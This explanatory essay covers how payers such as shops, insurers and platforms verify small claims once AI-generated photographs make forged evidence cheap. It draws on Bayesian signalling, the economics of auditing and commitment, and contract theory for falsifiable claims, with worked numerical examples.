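# Keeping AI verifiers honest when evidence is cheap to fabricate

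## How claims are checked and what cheap fakes change

Shops, insurers, banks and employers settle enormous numbers of small claims. A claimant asks for money, gives a reason and attaches evidence such as a photograph, receipt or scanned letter. Software now decides many of these claims, sometimes before a person has looked at them. This arrangement relied on the fact that convincing fake photographs took skill and time to make. Around the end of 2025, image generators that could produce them with little of either came into wide use.

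### A broken cup

A buyer finds a crack in the eight-dollar cup she ordered and sends the shop a photograph. Software checks that the price is under a set limit and that the photograph shows a cracked cup, then refunds her within minutes. She keeps the cup. Chinese platforms call this kind of refund "refund-only."

The buyer is the *claimant*, whoever asks for a payment or a decision and supplies evidence for it, true or false. The software is the *verifier*, the person or AI system that accepts or refuses the claim. The shop is the *payer*, which bears the cost of accepted claims and sets the rules for checking them. A verifier can be honest in a limited sense if its decisions depend on the facts rather than on forged evidence.

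On a marketplace, the party that approves a refund may not be the one that pays for it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*. They describe platforms that approve refunds automatically when the price and certain keywords fit. The platform writes those rules, but the merchants absorb the losses and cannot opt out. The platform therefore has less reason to check claims carefully than a shop spending its own money.

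A verifier can consult three things: submitted evidence, outside records and the cup itself. *Submitted evidence* is anything the claimant provides and could have forged, here the photograph and the accompanying message. An *outside record* is information that someone else holds and the claimant cannot alter, such as the courier's delivery scan or the shop's log of the buyer's earlier refunds. The photograph costs the shop almost nothing to look at. Records cost something to obtain and often don't settle the claim, since a delivery scan proves that a parcel arrived but not that the cup inside was whole. To inspect the cup, the shop needs it shipped back and someone to open the box, and even then that person may not be able to tell who broke it.

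This is why payers accept the photograph. Practical Ecommerce's *Fraud Prevention* explains that shops skip the return when handling and inspection would cost more than the merchandise. Staff time counts too, since a clerk paid $24 an hour who spends twenty minutes on the complaint costs as much as the cup. Zhang and colleagues also cite speed, customer trust, and perishable goods that nobody wants back. They note that Amazon and other global retailers have begun to adopt similar policies.

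Shops are only one example. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) lists banks that accept cheques by photograph, employers that repay expenses based on pictures of receipts, and insurers that pay for damage to cars and houses based on submitted images. A person still makes some of these decisions, but in all of them the payer sees only a picture of the object.

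### When a photograph is worth asking for

A photograph of a broken cup helps the verifier only if buyers whose cup broke can supply one more easily than buyers whose cup is intact. How sharp or persuasive the photograph looks does not matter in itself.

In an invented example, 1,000 buyers report a broken cup and 50 of them are lying. Of the 950 truthful buyers, 95% can send a photograph; the rest have thrown the pieces away or cannot get the app to work. Only 20% of the 50 liars can send one, perhaps because they are willing to smash the cup or have found a suitable picture online. On average, the shop receives 902.5 true photographs and 10 false ones, so about 1.1% of claims with photographs are false, compared with 5% of all claims. Of the 87.5 claims without a photograph, 40 are false, or about 46%.

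Suppose an image generator lets 95% of the cheats send a photograph too. False claims then make up 47.5 of the 950 claims with photographs, or 5%, which is the share the shop started with, so a photograph no longer helps the verifier tell true claims from false ones. Requiring one still turns away 47.5 truthful buyers, but it now stops only 2.5 cheats instead of 40.

The arithmetic is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

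odds that a claim is false, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (share of false claimants who can supply it ÷ share of true claimants who can)

When forgery is hard, the fraction is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 90. When forgery is easy, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Don Fallis of Northeastern University made the same point about video in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), before most payers had reason to worry. He argues that videos will carry less information once fakes are cheap and easy to make, since people trusted videos partly because faking them was slow and expensive. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) develops the argument using Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about a state of the world to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of that state. If 5% of all claims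 are false, and 5% of claims with a photograph are also false, the photograph carries no information about whether a claim is false.

Studies of the job market have measured what happens when written applications become easy to fake. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) presents evidence that, before language models spread, a well-tailored proposal predicted the effort a worker would put in, and effort predicted whether the job went well. Afterwards, proposals predicted employers' demand much more weakly, and among those written with the platform's own AI tool, better proposals went with *less* effort. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of a cover-letter tool on a large online labour platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers turned to applicants' work histories, moving from submitted evidence towards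 outside records. Because callbacks reflect employers' beliefs about workers rather than the workers' actual quality, the 52% fall shows how far employers stopped relying on the letters and is only indirect evidence of how uninformative the letters had become.

A signal can still carry some information when imitation is cheap. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If they cannot also sell output on the side, there is an equilibrium in which the market still learns who is able, because able workers submit more than the others find worth buying. Unless AI is very cheap, the ablest workers then work harder than they did before it existed. As the price of AI approaches zero, it stops being worthwhile for any worker to try to stand out. An honest buyer with a cracked cup has little room for this kind of escalation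 in any case. She can take some trouble to add a second angle or a short video, but a cheat with a good enough generator can do the same.

### Cheap forgery brings new cheats

We have assumed so far that the number of cheats stays at 50, but it probably would not. The *fabrication cost*, *f*, is the cost of making convincing false evidence, and the *payout*, *t*, is the amount paid for an accepted claim. If nobody checks further, forging is profitable whenever *t* is greater than *f*. (Closer checks and penalties change this calculation, and the theory of audits deals with them.) Forging a picture to get back $8 lost money when a passable fake took $30 worth of editing work, but it is profitable when the fake costs a few cents.

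Suppose the easy money attracts another 50 cheats, equally well equipped.

| | Forging is hard | Forging is easy | Forging is easy and 50 more cheats arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims with a photograph | 902.5 | 902.5 | 902.5 |
| False claims with a photograph | 10 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Share of these claims that are false | 1.1% | 5% | 9.5% |

When photographs were hard to forge, they helped the shop tell true claims from false ones, and the difficulty of forging them kept many false claims from being submitted. Now that forgery is easy, the shop has lost both protections. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same change in scientific publishing, where the work of producing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. AI has reduced that work without comparably reducing the work of checking papers.

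The fall in *f* matters most where *t* is small, because large frauds were already worth some effort. Small claims are also the ones that payers automated. Press reports fit this, though they are weak evidence. The Asia Business Daily's *Anyone Can Tell These Photos Are Strange* (November 2025) says that Chinese buyers who send AI-made pictures often do so over goods priced under 100 yuan, around 14 US dollars. It is much harder to say how many previously honest people have started cheating. Ravelin, which sells fraud detection and so has an interest in the result, surveyed 6,200 shoppers and reports that 65% think AI has made false refund claims easier. That figure measures opinion and doesn't show how many people have made such claims.

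### Misjudged forgeries and traceless ones

The fakes that reach the newspapers tend to be bad. *China consumers use AI to alter product photos* (Lu) describes a seller of electric toothbrushes who received a picture of a rusty one and complained of problems that "go against common sense". *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles pizzeria owner recognised a generated photograph of a burnt pizza as fake, and *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a similar case at a café. In a real case like that of the broken cup, Wang Qiang, a craft seller in Xi'an, told Chinese reporters that a buyer had claimed a refund for a crack and that a detection tool had labelled the picture AI-generated. All these sellers noticed something, but forgeries that nobody notices go unreported, so these stories don't show how many succeed.

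A verifier can accept a forged photograph because it misses signs of forgery that a better verifier would have caught, or because the image contains no such signs.

For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. They had six image generators produce a counterpart to each, then showed the results to 136 people without forensic training and to four AI models that can read images. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced raw tomatoes. All four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, cited the natural look of the textures and lighting. A human participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food with good tomatoes.

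On 15.2% of the images, however, the people and the models were both wrong. Since the models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, all of these images must have been forgeries that passed as real. Tan and colleagues conclude that no method that relies on looking at the image can authenticate them. That goes slightly beyond their evidence, because the participants were laypeople who could not zoom in, and a forensic examiner or a newer model might find something. Tan and colleagues also expect newer generators to change the exact figures within weeks. In practice, though, some forgeries would still fool any person or model a shop could plausibly afford to check them.

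Misjudged forgeries and traceless ones need different remedies. Better software, or better instructions to the existing software, can reduce the number of misjudged forgeries. When a forgery leaves no trace, examining the picture more carefully won't help, so the verifier has to check an outside record or the object itself. Debevoise suggests countermeasures of both kinds to insurers. Detection software improves the reading of submitted evidence. Site visits let the insurer examine the object, as do original documents sent by post when the claim depends on a document. Extra photographs from several angles and live video, with an adjuster telling the claimant where to point the camera, fall in between. The claimant still supplies these images, but they are harder to fake.

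The test from the cup example also applies to how much harder it is to fake a claim when sellers ask for more evidence. Sellers quoted by The Asia Business Daily say that suspect buyers refuse to send other angles or a video. A refusal helps identify fraud only as long as honest buyers refuse less often than dishonest ones. Some honest buyers will refuse too, because they have thrown the cup away or lost patience over a few yuan, and the difference in refusal rates will disappear as false video becomes as easy to make as false stills.

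### False acceptances and false alarms

The mistakes so far have all been *false acceptances*, in which the verifier pays a false claim. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, in which it refuses a true claim or treats it as suspect. A verifier can nearly always reduce one by allowing more of the other. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite work by Jabarian and Imas showing that detectors of AI output face this trade-off between false accusations and missed detections.

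In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and missed 34.6% of the fakes. They rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because they mistook the creases and warping of ordinary thermal paper for signs of forgery. The models rejected no real photographs, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes made by the most convincing generator, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while people caught 48.5% of them.

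Suppose these people and models judged the claims for the 1,000 broken cups, with 902.5 true photographs and 47.5 forgeries, all from that generator. The people would stop about 23 cheats and refuse about 323 honest buyers, or fourteen for every cheat stopped. At $8 a cup, they would save the shop $184 and withhold nearly $2,600 from customers who were owed it. The models would refuse no honest buyers and stop about three cheats. These estimates are rough because half the images in the experiment were fake and the participants knew that some would be. People who expected 5% might well accuse less often. But true claims so outnumber false ones that even with a modest rate of false alarms, the shop would refuse more honest buyers than cheats.

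The two mistakes also harm different people. A false acceptance costs the payer money, or the merchant if a platform has shifted the loss. When there is a false alarm, an honest claimant waits for her money or never gets it. Debevoise warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims, and lists bad-faith lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customer trust among the risks of treating a claim as fraud. A shop that wrongly refuses an eight-dollar claim faces much less risk, because most buyers will not sue over a cup. It may also never learn that it was wrong.

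## The theory of audits: which claims to check and how often

A payer that no longer trusts photographs can pay for a closer check, or *audit*, at cost *c*. It can send someone to look at the car, ask for the cup back, or ring the garage named on the bill. Few payers can afford to audit every small claim, so most must choose which claims to audit and how often. Economists call the theory of this choice *costly state verification*. In it, one side knows the facts and the other can pay to learn them. Picard's *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (2025) also covers *costly state falsification*, in which the claimant spends money to make a false claim look true. That approach lets the claimant choose how much to forge, but here we assume he either forges or doesn't.

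### Why an unchecked payment has to be fixed

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked why many loans require a fixed repayment when a firm and its investor could share risk by letting the repayment rise in good years and fall in bad ones. In his model, only the firm sees its profit unless the investor verifies it. Verification is error-free but uses up resources, and the firm bears that cost.

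Suppose that under the contract the firm must pay 50 after a good year and 30 after a middling one, with no verification. After a good year the firm will report a middling one and pay 30. Since the firm always picks the smallest payment it can make without a check, the contract can set a single sum, *C*, for every outcome that nobody verifies. When the investor verifies, the payment can depend on the true profit. But the firm decides whether to request verification, and it will do so only if the payment plus the cost of the check is less than *C*. Townsend proved that a contract leaves the firm no reason to misreport exactly when every unverified payment equals *C* and every verified payment, plus the cost of the check, is less than *C*.

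Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract verifies every profit below some cut-off and none above it. The firm pays *C* in an ordinary year and keeps its books closed, but in a bad year it defaults, outsiders inspect the books, and it pays less. This is a debt contract in which bankruptcy serves as the audit. Its advantage, as Lacker explains in *Why Is There Debt?*, is that it keeps costly verification as rare as possible. Gale and Hellwig (1985) also arrived at the standard debt contract in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, and found that whenever a costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would with full information.

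The same algebra describes insurance. The policyholder pays a premium *C*, bears small losses herself, and files a claim only when her loss exceeds a deductible. The insurer then verifies the loss and pays. The result also implies that a shop that never checks cannot make its refund depend on whether the cup broke, because everyone who wants the money will report a broken cup. Asking for a photograph used to be a weak check, but it no longer works when photographs are easy to forge.

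### Leaving the audit to chance

Under the debt contract every report of a bad year triggers an audit. Townsend showed in the same paper that this wastes money. A firm that falsely reports a bad year is certain to be caught and lose everything, which is a stronger threat than is needed to keep it honest. If the investor audits bad reports at random, with a probability slightly below one, lying still doesn't pay and the two sides save some of the cost of checking. Townsend imagined a machine, or an urn, that both sides know draws audits with the agreed probability. He called the finding "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme", meaning his own earlier result. Lacker agrees that in this theory debt is best only if one rules out random audits by assumption.

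In a later paper, *Information constrained insurance*, Townsend computed some examples in which one household reports how urgently it needs goods and another shares with it. When an audit uses up 5% of all goods, the best plan audits the most urgent reports 48% of the time, the next most urgent 37%, and the others almost never. When an audit uses up 20%, the first two rates fall to 41% and 21%, and at 50% the best plan has no audits. In the 5% case, hidden information alone did as much harm as destroying 1.2% of the goods, and requiring all-or-nothing audits raised this to 2.6%. With a second set of preferences, the figures were 0.3% and 3.1%.

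*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) showed that the case for random audits holds very generally, for both taxes and insurance. It also showed, surprisingly, that the payer should reward claimants who pass an audit.

Rewarding claims that pass an audit can make lying less attractive at no cost to the insurer. In an invented example, an insurer audits 10% of claims and pays $40 on each true one. It could instead pay $39 on claims it doesn't audit and $49 on those that pass. An honest claimant would still receive $40 on average, but a cheat, who never passes an audit, could get at most $39. Honest claimants would face slightly more uncertainty, but this does little harm while the reward is small.

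Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, reached a similar result for someone, such as a tax collector, who extracts money from people whose wealth he cannot see. In their model, the people who report the least wealth are audited the most, and an audit never leaves a truthful reporter worse off. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, worked out the best insurance contract under random audits for policyholders whose aversion to risk does not change with wealth. Above a threshold, the insurer covers every further dollar of damage on a verified claim, while an unverified claim carries an extra deductible.

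### How often a payer has to audit

Let *q* be the share of claims that the payer audits and *d* the *detection probability*, the chance that an audit of a false claim exposes it. A cheat spends *f* on the forgery. With probability *qd* an audit exposes him, and he loses the *penalty*, *B*, on top of the refusal. Otherwise he collects *t*. If he cares only about his average gain, he expects

(1 − qd) × t − qd × B − f

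and cheating stops paying when this is zero or less, which means

**q × d ≥ (t − f) ÷ (t + B)**

Suppose an accepted claim pays $40 and an audit always exposes a false one, so that *d* is 1. The payer must then audit at least these shares of claims:

| Fabrication cost | No penalty | Penalty of $40 | Penalty of $360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 37.5% | 18.75% | 3.75% |
| $10 | 75% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
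| $0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The cost of forging evidence used to deter cheating whether or not the cheat was caught. When that cost disappears, only audits and penalties remain as deterrents. Without a penalty, the payer must go from auditing three claims in eight to auditing all of them. With a penalty of $360, the audit rate still rises by a factor of 2.7, but only to one claim in ten, which some payers could manage.

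Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, derive the corresponding condition for deterring policyholders who dislike risk and can forge evidence for free. Deterring these policyholders takes fewer audits, because the possible penalty weighs more with them than the possible gain. But a payer should audit slightly more often than the rate at which cheating breaks even, because at that rate a cheat has no reason to be honest. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that people who are indifferent between cheating and honesty will do whatever hurts the payer most.

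Deterring everyone can also cost more than it saves. If forgery is free and carries no penalty, the payer has to audit every claim to do so, which costs $10 per claim when *c* is 10. If only 5% of claims would be false without audits, paying the false ones costs an average of $2 per claim submitted, so the payer does better to tolerate the fraud. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) makes this point about insurers, for whom eliminating all fraud is not always the cheapest policy. The $2 figure assumes that the share of false claims stays at 5%, but easy refunds give more people a reason to cheat.

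### Audits that miss forgeries

In Townsend's model and in Border and Sobel's, an audit always exposes a false claim. Real audits miss some, so the payer has to audit more claims to deter false ones. With a penalty of $40 and free forgery, the audit rate times the detection rate (*q* times *d*) must be at least one half. If an audit exposes 80% of false claims, the payer must audit 62.5% of claims. If it exposes exactly half, the payer must audit all of them. If it exposes less than half, even auditing every claim won't deter false ones.

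Many payers have not faced this limit before. When forging evidence cost $25, they could deter false claims by auditing about 47% of all claims, even if the audits exposed only 40% of the false claims they checked. If forging is free, they would have to audit 125% of claims, which is impossible.

Better generators also lower *d* whenever the audit is a second look at the picture. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people and AI models each caught fewer than half of the most convincing fakes. Suppose a shop used a model with the 5.9% detection rate found there to examine every photograph. The checks would cost almost nothing, but the shop would still need a penalty of about $640 to deter a cheat on a $40 claim.

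Random audits still work when forgery is cheap only if the auditor looks beyond the submitted evidence, at an outside record or at the object itself. An inspector who goes to see the car is just as likely to detect a false claim however good the photograph is, and a clerk who telephones the garage may catch a flawlessly forged invoice. Even then, the detection probability *d* may be well below 1, because inspecting a returned cup, for example, may not show who cracked it.

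### What limits the penalty

Under this condition, a large enough penalty *B* lets the payer deter everyone at almost no cost, because the audit probability *q* can be close to zero. Border and Sobel trace the idea to Gary Becker and George Stigler's work on the economics of crime. They exclude such penalties from their own model by assuming that nobody can surrender more than he owns, and they note that the law also limits punishment. They also rule out enormous rewards given with a tiny probability to those who pass an audit, since at some point nobody would believe the offer.

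Some existing penalties are large enough that they could deter cheating even with infrequent audits. Das and colleagues cite China's export controls, which carry fines of five to ten times the illicit turnover, and Virginia's toll roads, where an evading driver owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. If checks always succeed and cheating costs nothing, fines of China's size deter cheating at audit rates of 10% to 20%, and the full Virginia fee deters evasion of a $5 toll at just under 5%. In Das and colleagues' model, raising the penalty or making audits cheaper never hurts the payer.

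That model assumes that audits never condemn an honest person. Suppose instead that they wrongly condemn 5% of the honest claimants they examine. If forgery is free, the payout is $40 and there is no penalty, the payer audits all of 1,000 honest claimants, and 50 of them lose $40 each. With a $360 penalty, the payer audits 100 of them, and five lose $400 each. Honest claimants lose $2,000 in total either way. The heavier penalty saves the payer 900 audits but concentrates the same loss on fewer people. Courts and regulators are likely to object more to those five cases than to the 50.

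A penalty also has to be collectable. Many automated refunds go out within minutes, so any audit comes afterwards. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that someone audited after the event has already had the benefit, which limits the punishment. If the payer cannot recover the refund, the condition tightens to *qd* ≥ (*t* − *f*) ÷ *B*. A penalty of $360 then requires audits of 11% of claims instead of 10%. A penalty of $40 requires audits of every claim, and a smaller penalty does not deter at any audit rate.

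Shops and platforms can seldom fine anyone, so they usually threaten to close the account. This hurts a cheat only as much as it costs him to open another and make it look respectable. If that costs $5 and forging evidence is free, the payer is back to auditing 89% of $40 claims, even if audits are perfect and it can withhold the refund. The payer could instead require a deposit with each claim, though this would turn away honest claimants who are short of cash. The deposit would work like collateral, which Lacker argues serves mainly to keep borrowers honest, because a borrower who falsely says he can't pay loses as much as he saves.

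### Once nobody cheats, auditing does not pay

Suppose a payer announces that it will audit 10% of claims, with a penalty of $360 for cheating, and everyone believes it, so nobody cheats. Each audit then costs $10 and finds only a true claim. The payer would save money by quietly skipping the audits, and claimants who can work this out will not believe the announcement. *The fog of fraud* (Lang and Wambach, 2008) describes this problem for insurers. Border and Sobel noticed that rewards make it worse, because the payer must then pay for the audit and also give the honest claimant a bonus.

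The missing ingredient is *commitment*, the ability to keep auditing at the announced rate even when an audit loses money. Without it, the payer audits only when it expects to gain. If false claims are rare, it stops auditing and cheating becomes profitable. If false claims are common, it audits everything and cheating stops. The two sides can settle only where an audit just breaks even. An audit costs *c* and saves *t* when the claim turns out to be false, so the share of false claims has to be

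share of false claims = c ÷ t

With *c* at $10 and *t* at $40, a quarter of all claims are false. If audits expose only half the false claims they examine, that share doubles to half. Bourgeon and Picard's formula also gives *c* ÷ *t* when the insurer pays honest claims in full, as does Lang and Wambach's when the insurer keeps none of the fine.

Without commitment, the share of claims that are false does not depend on the penalty or the cost of fabrication. A harsher penalty only leads the payer to audit less often. If forgery is free and the penalty is $360, a payer that can commit spends $1 per claim on audits and pays no false claims. A payer that cannot commit loses $10 per claim, whether it audits every claim or pays them all, including the quarter that are false.

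The formula applies only if enough people are willing to cheat and an audit costs less than the payout. If at most 5% of claims would be false even without audits, a $10 audit is never worth its cost, so the payer never audits and everyone willing to cheat does. If an audit costs as much as the payout, as with the eight-dollar cup that takes a clerk twenty minutes to check, auditing is unprofitable however many people cheat.

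Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, found much the same when a buyer audits a producer's reported costs. A buyer that cannot commit to an audit policy in advance audits at random, and more often than one that can, but still cannot be sure the reports are honest.

### Ways to keep the payer auditing

One proposal is to delegate auditing. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can make binding promises only about publicly visible totals, because outsiders cannot see in detail how it spends its audit budget. Such promises can achieve what full commitment would if the government hands audit policy to a manager and pays him according to the same totals, but not if it runs the audits itself. The manager has his own reasons to audit, so the government's wish to save money no longer determines audit policy.

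Another remedy is to make each audit cheaper for the payer. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, showed that the outcome depends on whether insurers can credibly commit to auditing, and proposed a common agency to subsidise their audits. If the agency paid $8 of the $10 audit cost, the share of false claims in the example would fall from 25% to 5%. Letting the payer keep part of the fine also works, because the payer then gains more from catching a false claim than the refund it saves. Lang and Wambach report that few insurers have adopted such subsidies or asked an outside body to vouch for their audit rates.

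An insurer may deter more fraud by keeping its audit rate secret than by committing to a published one, because people who dislike unknown odds assume the worst about a rate they haven't been told. One insurance executive said that publishing the figures might encourage more customers to attempt fraud. The argument is plausible for a policyholder who makes one claim in ten years, but weaker for someone who can submit fifty small forged claims from different accounts and estimate the audit rate from how many are refused.

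Bourgeon and Picard describe a remedy that insurers may already be using. An auditor may find a clause that lets the insurer pay less on an honest claim, so an audit can recover money even when it finds no fraud. If audits cut honest $40 claims by an average of 10%, an audit would break even with one false claim in six instead of one in four. At 25%, audits would break even with no fraud at all. Bourgeon and Picard prove that some nitpicking is worthwhile when insurers cannot commit to an audit policy, even though honest people may have to lose from it. Nitpicking is harmful when insurers can commit, and in that case honest people should gain from an audit, as Mookherjee and Png found.

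### Whether software can supply the commitment

A few lines of code can now replace Townsend's urn. A shop can program its claims system to pick one claim in ten at random and send it to an inspector, and the program will keep doing this no matter how many of the last hundred audited claims were honest. Human managers find it hard to keep auditing at the same rate when someone is asking them to cut costs.

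But the shop wrote the program and can rewrite it at any time. A fixed rule commits the payer only to the extent that something stops the payer from changing it, such as a contract, a regulator, or published audit counts that an outsider checks. Claimants also have to know about the rule, since an audit rate deters only people who believe in it. Bourgeon and Picard observe that an insurer that owes bonuses to honest claimants would need to announce how many claims it audits, and would gain by concealing the number. The program fixes *q*, but people still carry out the inspections, and a payer can save money by shortening them, which lowers *d* while the audit rate stays at 10%.

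Software helps more with commitment when it makes audits cheap. If a program can compare a claim with a courier's records for ten cents, and the records always expose a lie, auditing a $40 claim breaks even when one claim in 400 is false. The payer will then want to keep checking without having promised to. A program that only rereads the photograph for ten cents may be worth running for the few fakes it finds, but it will hardly deter anyone, as the $640 penalty showed.

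### More claims than audits

So far we have assumed that the payer can always buy another audit, but a claims department has a fixed number of inspectors. Suppose it can audit 120 claims, receives 1,000 honest ones, and needs an audit rate of 10% to deter cheating. It audits 12%, and nobody cheats. If 300 false claims then arrive together, the rate drops to 9.2% and cheating pays. More people cheat, and each false claim lowers the rate further. The department can deter one person acting alone but not a large group, and free forgery makes such a group easier to assemble. This is why Das and colleagues judge an audit policy by the worst pattern of behaviour that claimants could settle into, including when the payer has a fixed budget.

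In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) work out how to use a fixed number of audits when people ask for different amounts and all want more. The payer sets a cut-off for each person. Anyone who asks for less than their cut-off receives the cut-off amount without risk of an audit. Anyone who asks for more enters a pool from which the payer selects people to audit at random, with larger requests more likely to be selected. People who pass an audit receive what they are due, people who fail receive nothing, and people in the pool who are not audited receive somewhat less than they asked for. As in Mookherjee and Png's work, honest claimants do better if they are audited. With very many claimants, the solution becomes the same as in the older theory, where each audit has a price.

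Brzustowski and Erlanson's plan resembles the rule many shops use of paying small refunds without checking the claim. But their payer gives the basic amount to everyone, so nobody gains by lying to get it. A shop pays small refunds only to people who report a fault, so a customer with an undamaged cup can collect one by inventing a crack.

Claims also arrive one at a time, and the payer often has to decide on one before seeing the next. Taori (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification*, studies an employer who fills several identical posts from a stream of applicants but can check fewer applicants than there are posts. While open posts outnumber the remaining checks, the employer does equally well in expectation by hiring the next applicant unchecked, by checking her if she reports a quality above a certain threshold, or by choosing randomly between the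 two, because the expected gain from checking now equals the value of saving the check for later. Once the number of remaining checks equals the number of open posts, checking above the threshold is strictly better. Taori's employer pays nothing for the checks and they never fail, so the result concerns only when to use them. A payer can improve on picking at random if some claims look more suspicious than others. Schiller (2003), in *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*, finds that audits become more effective when insurers base them on such signals.

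The same shortage arises inside a single long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines what a fixed number of spot checks reveals about a text with many factual statements, such as an AI-written summary. The checks reveal least when the text has only a few errors. If one statement is false and a reader checks 20 at random, she has a 20% chance of finding it among 100 statements and a 2% chance among 1,000. In the experiments, the researchers already knew which statements were true and the checks never failed, so real reviewers would do worse. The paper recommends increasing the number of checks with the number of statements, or limiting the length of the text. A claims department with 120 audits could likewise hire more inspectors as claims increase, or limit how many claims each customer may make, which works only if customers cannot easily open new accounts.

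## The theory of forged evidence: contracts when claims can be falsified

An audit can establish whether a parcel arrived, but not how much a sprained neck hurts, however many inspectors the payer hires. When an audit can't settle a claim, the payer has only the submitted evidence, and its only protection is that false evidence takes the claimant money or effort to produce. Costly state falsification is the theory of what the payer should do in this position when the claimant can choose how far to exaggerate.

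Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied risk sharing between a person with an uncertain income who dislikes risk and a person with a safe income who doesn't mind it. Ideally the second would bear all the risk, but the first can pay to make his income look different from what it is. For a broad class of falsification costs, under the best contract that gives him no reason to do this, his net payment to the second person is constant over the lowest incomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each further dollar of income. Full insurance would require the payment to rise by the whole dollar, so he keeps part of the risk. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may lead him to falsify, though never at the highest incomes.

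### How far a claimant exaggerates

Suppose a policyholder has a true loss of *x* dollars and claims *y*. The insurer pays a share *a* of whatever she claims, and the forgery costs her more the further she strays from the truth. She ends up with

a × y − (g ÷ 2) × (y − x)²

where *g* measures how steeply the cost of forging climbs. Another dollar of exaggeration earns her *a* and costs her *g* × (*y* − *x*), so she stops where the two are equal:

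**y − x = a ÷ g**

If *a* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.01, she adds $80 to her claim. If *g* falls to 0.001, she adds $800. The amount she adds doesn't depend on her true loss, so the owner of a scratched door adds as much as the owner of a wrecked car.

She also spends more on forging when it is cheaper. She spends $32 to support the $80 exaggeration, which brings in $64, and $320 to support the $800 one, which brings in $640.

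The squared cost suits a padded repair bill, where an extra $50 is easy to hide but $5,000 requires a dishonest garage. It suits AI-generated images less well, because a fake picture of a flooded kitchen costs no more to make than one of a damp patch. Only the policy's maximum or the claimant's fear of looking absurd then limits the claim.

### Why the payer flattens the payout

The insurer cannot change *g*, but it can lower *a*. Exaggeration then falls in proportion to *a*, and spending on forgery falls with the square of *a*. However, policyholders get worse insurance.

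Suppose the insurer pays a fixed sum plus the share *a*, with the fixed sum set so that the average payout equals the average loss, and that carrying the whole risk would be as bad for the policyholder as losing $200 for certain. In the usual approximation, carrying a fraction 1 − *a* of the risk costs her 200 × (1 − *a*)². She also spends *a*² ÷ 2*g* on forgery, which gains policyholders nothing on average because the insurer has already allowed for it. The best contract minimizes the sum of these two costs.

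When *g* is 0.01, the best share is 0.8 and the total cost is $40. When *g* is 0.001, the best share falls to about 0.29 and the total cost rises to $143. If the insurer kept paying 0.8, its customers' total cost would be $328, and they would be better off with no insurance.

If the average loss is $1,000, payouts change like this:

| True loss | Payout when forging is harder (*g* = 0.01) | Payout when forging is easier (*g* = 0.001) |
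|---|---|---|
| $500 | $600 | $857 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,800 | $1,286 |

Someone who really lost $2,000 used to be $200 short and is now $714 short, because other people could forge more easily. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) finds the same pattern in a more general model. The best contract in that model overpays small losses and underpays large ones. It allows some exaggeration because eliminating it would mean even less insurance.

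Their insurer can see that a loss occurred and is unsure only of its size. But a shop often cannot tell whether the cup broke at all, so it cannot safely include a fixed sum in its refunds.

### Sprained necks and broken bones

Insurers may have been flattening payouts long before image generators existed. In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) predicted that insurers would pay less of each additional dollar claimed where exaggeration is easier, and tested this on injury claims from American car accidents. Sprains are easier to exaggerate than fractures or burns, which a doctor can see, because diagnosing a sprain depends largely on the patient's account.

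The University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* reports that, across nearly 13,000 claims, insurers paid an extra 71 cents for each additional dollar of financial loss from sprains and 78 cents for other injuries. They paid 71 cents per additional dollar on claims that included lost wages, which a claimant can inflate by staying home longer, and 80 cents on the rest. Payments for pain and suffering usually rise with the financial loss. When Crocker and Tennyson included them, the figures were $1.02 for sprains and $1.54 for other injuries, a much wider gap.

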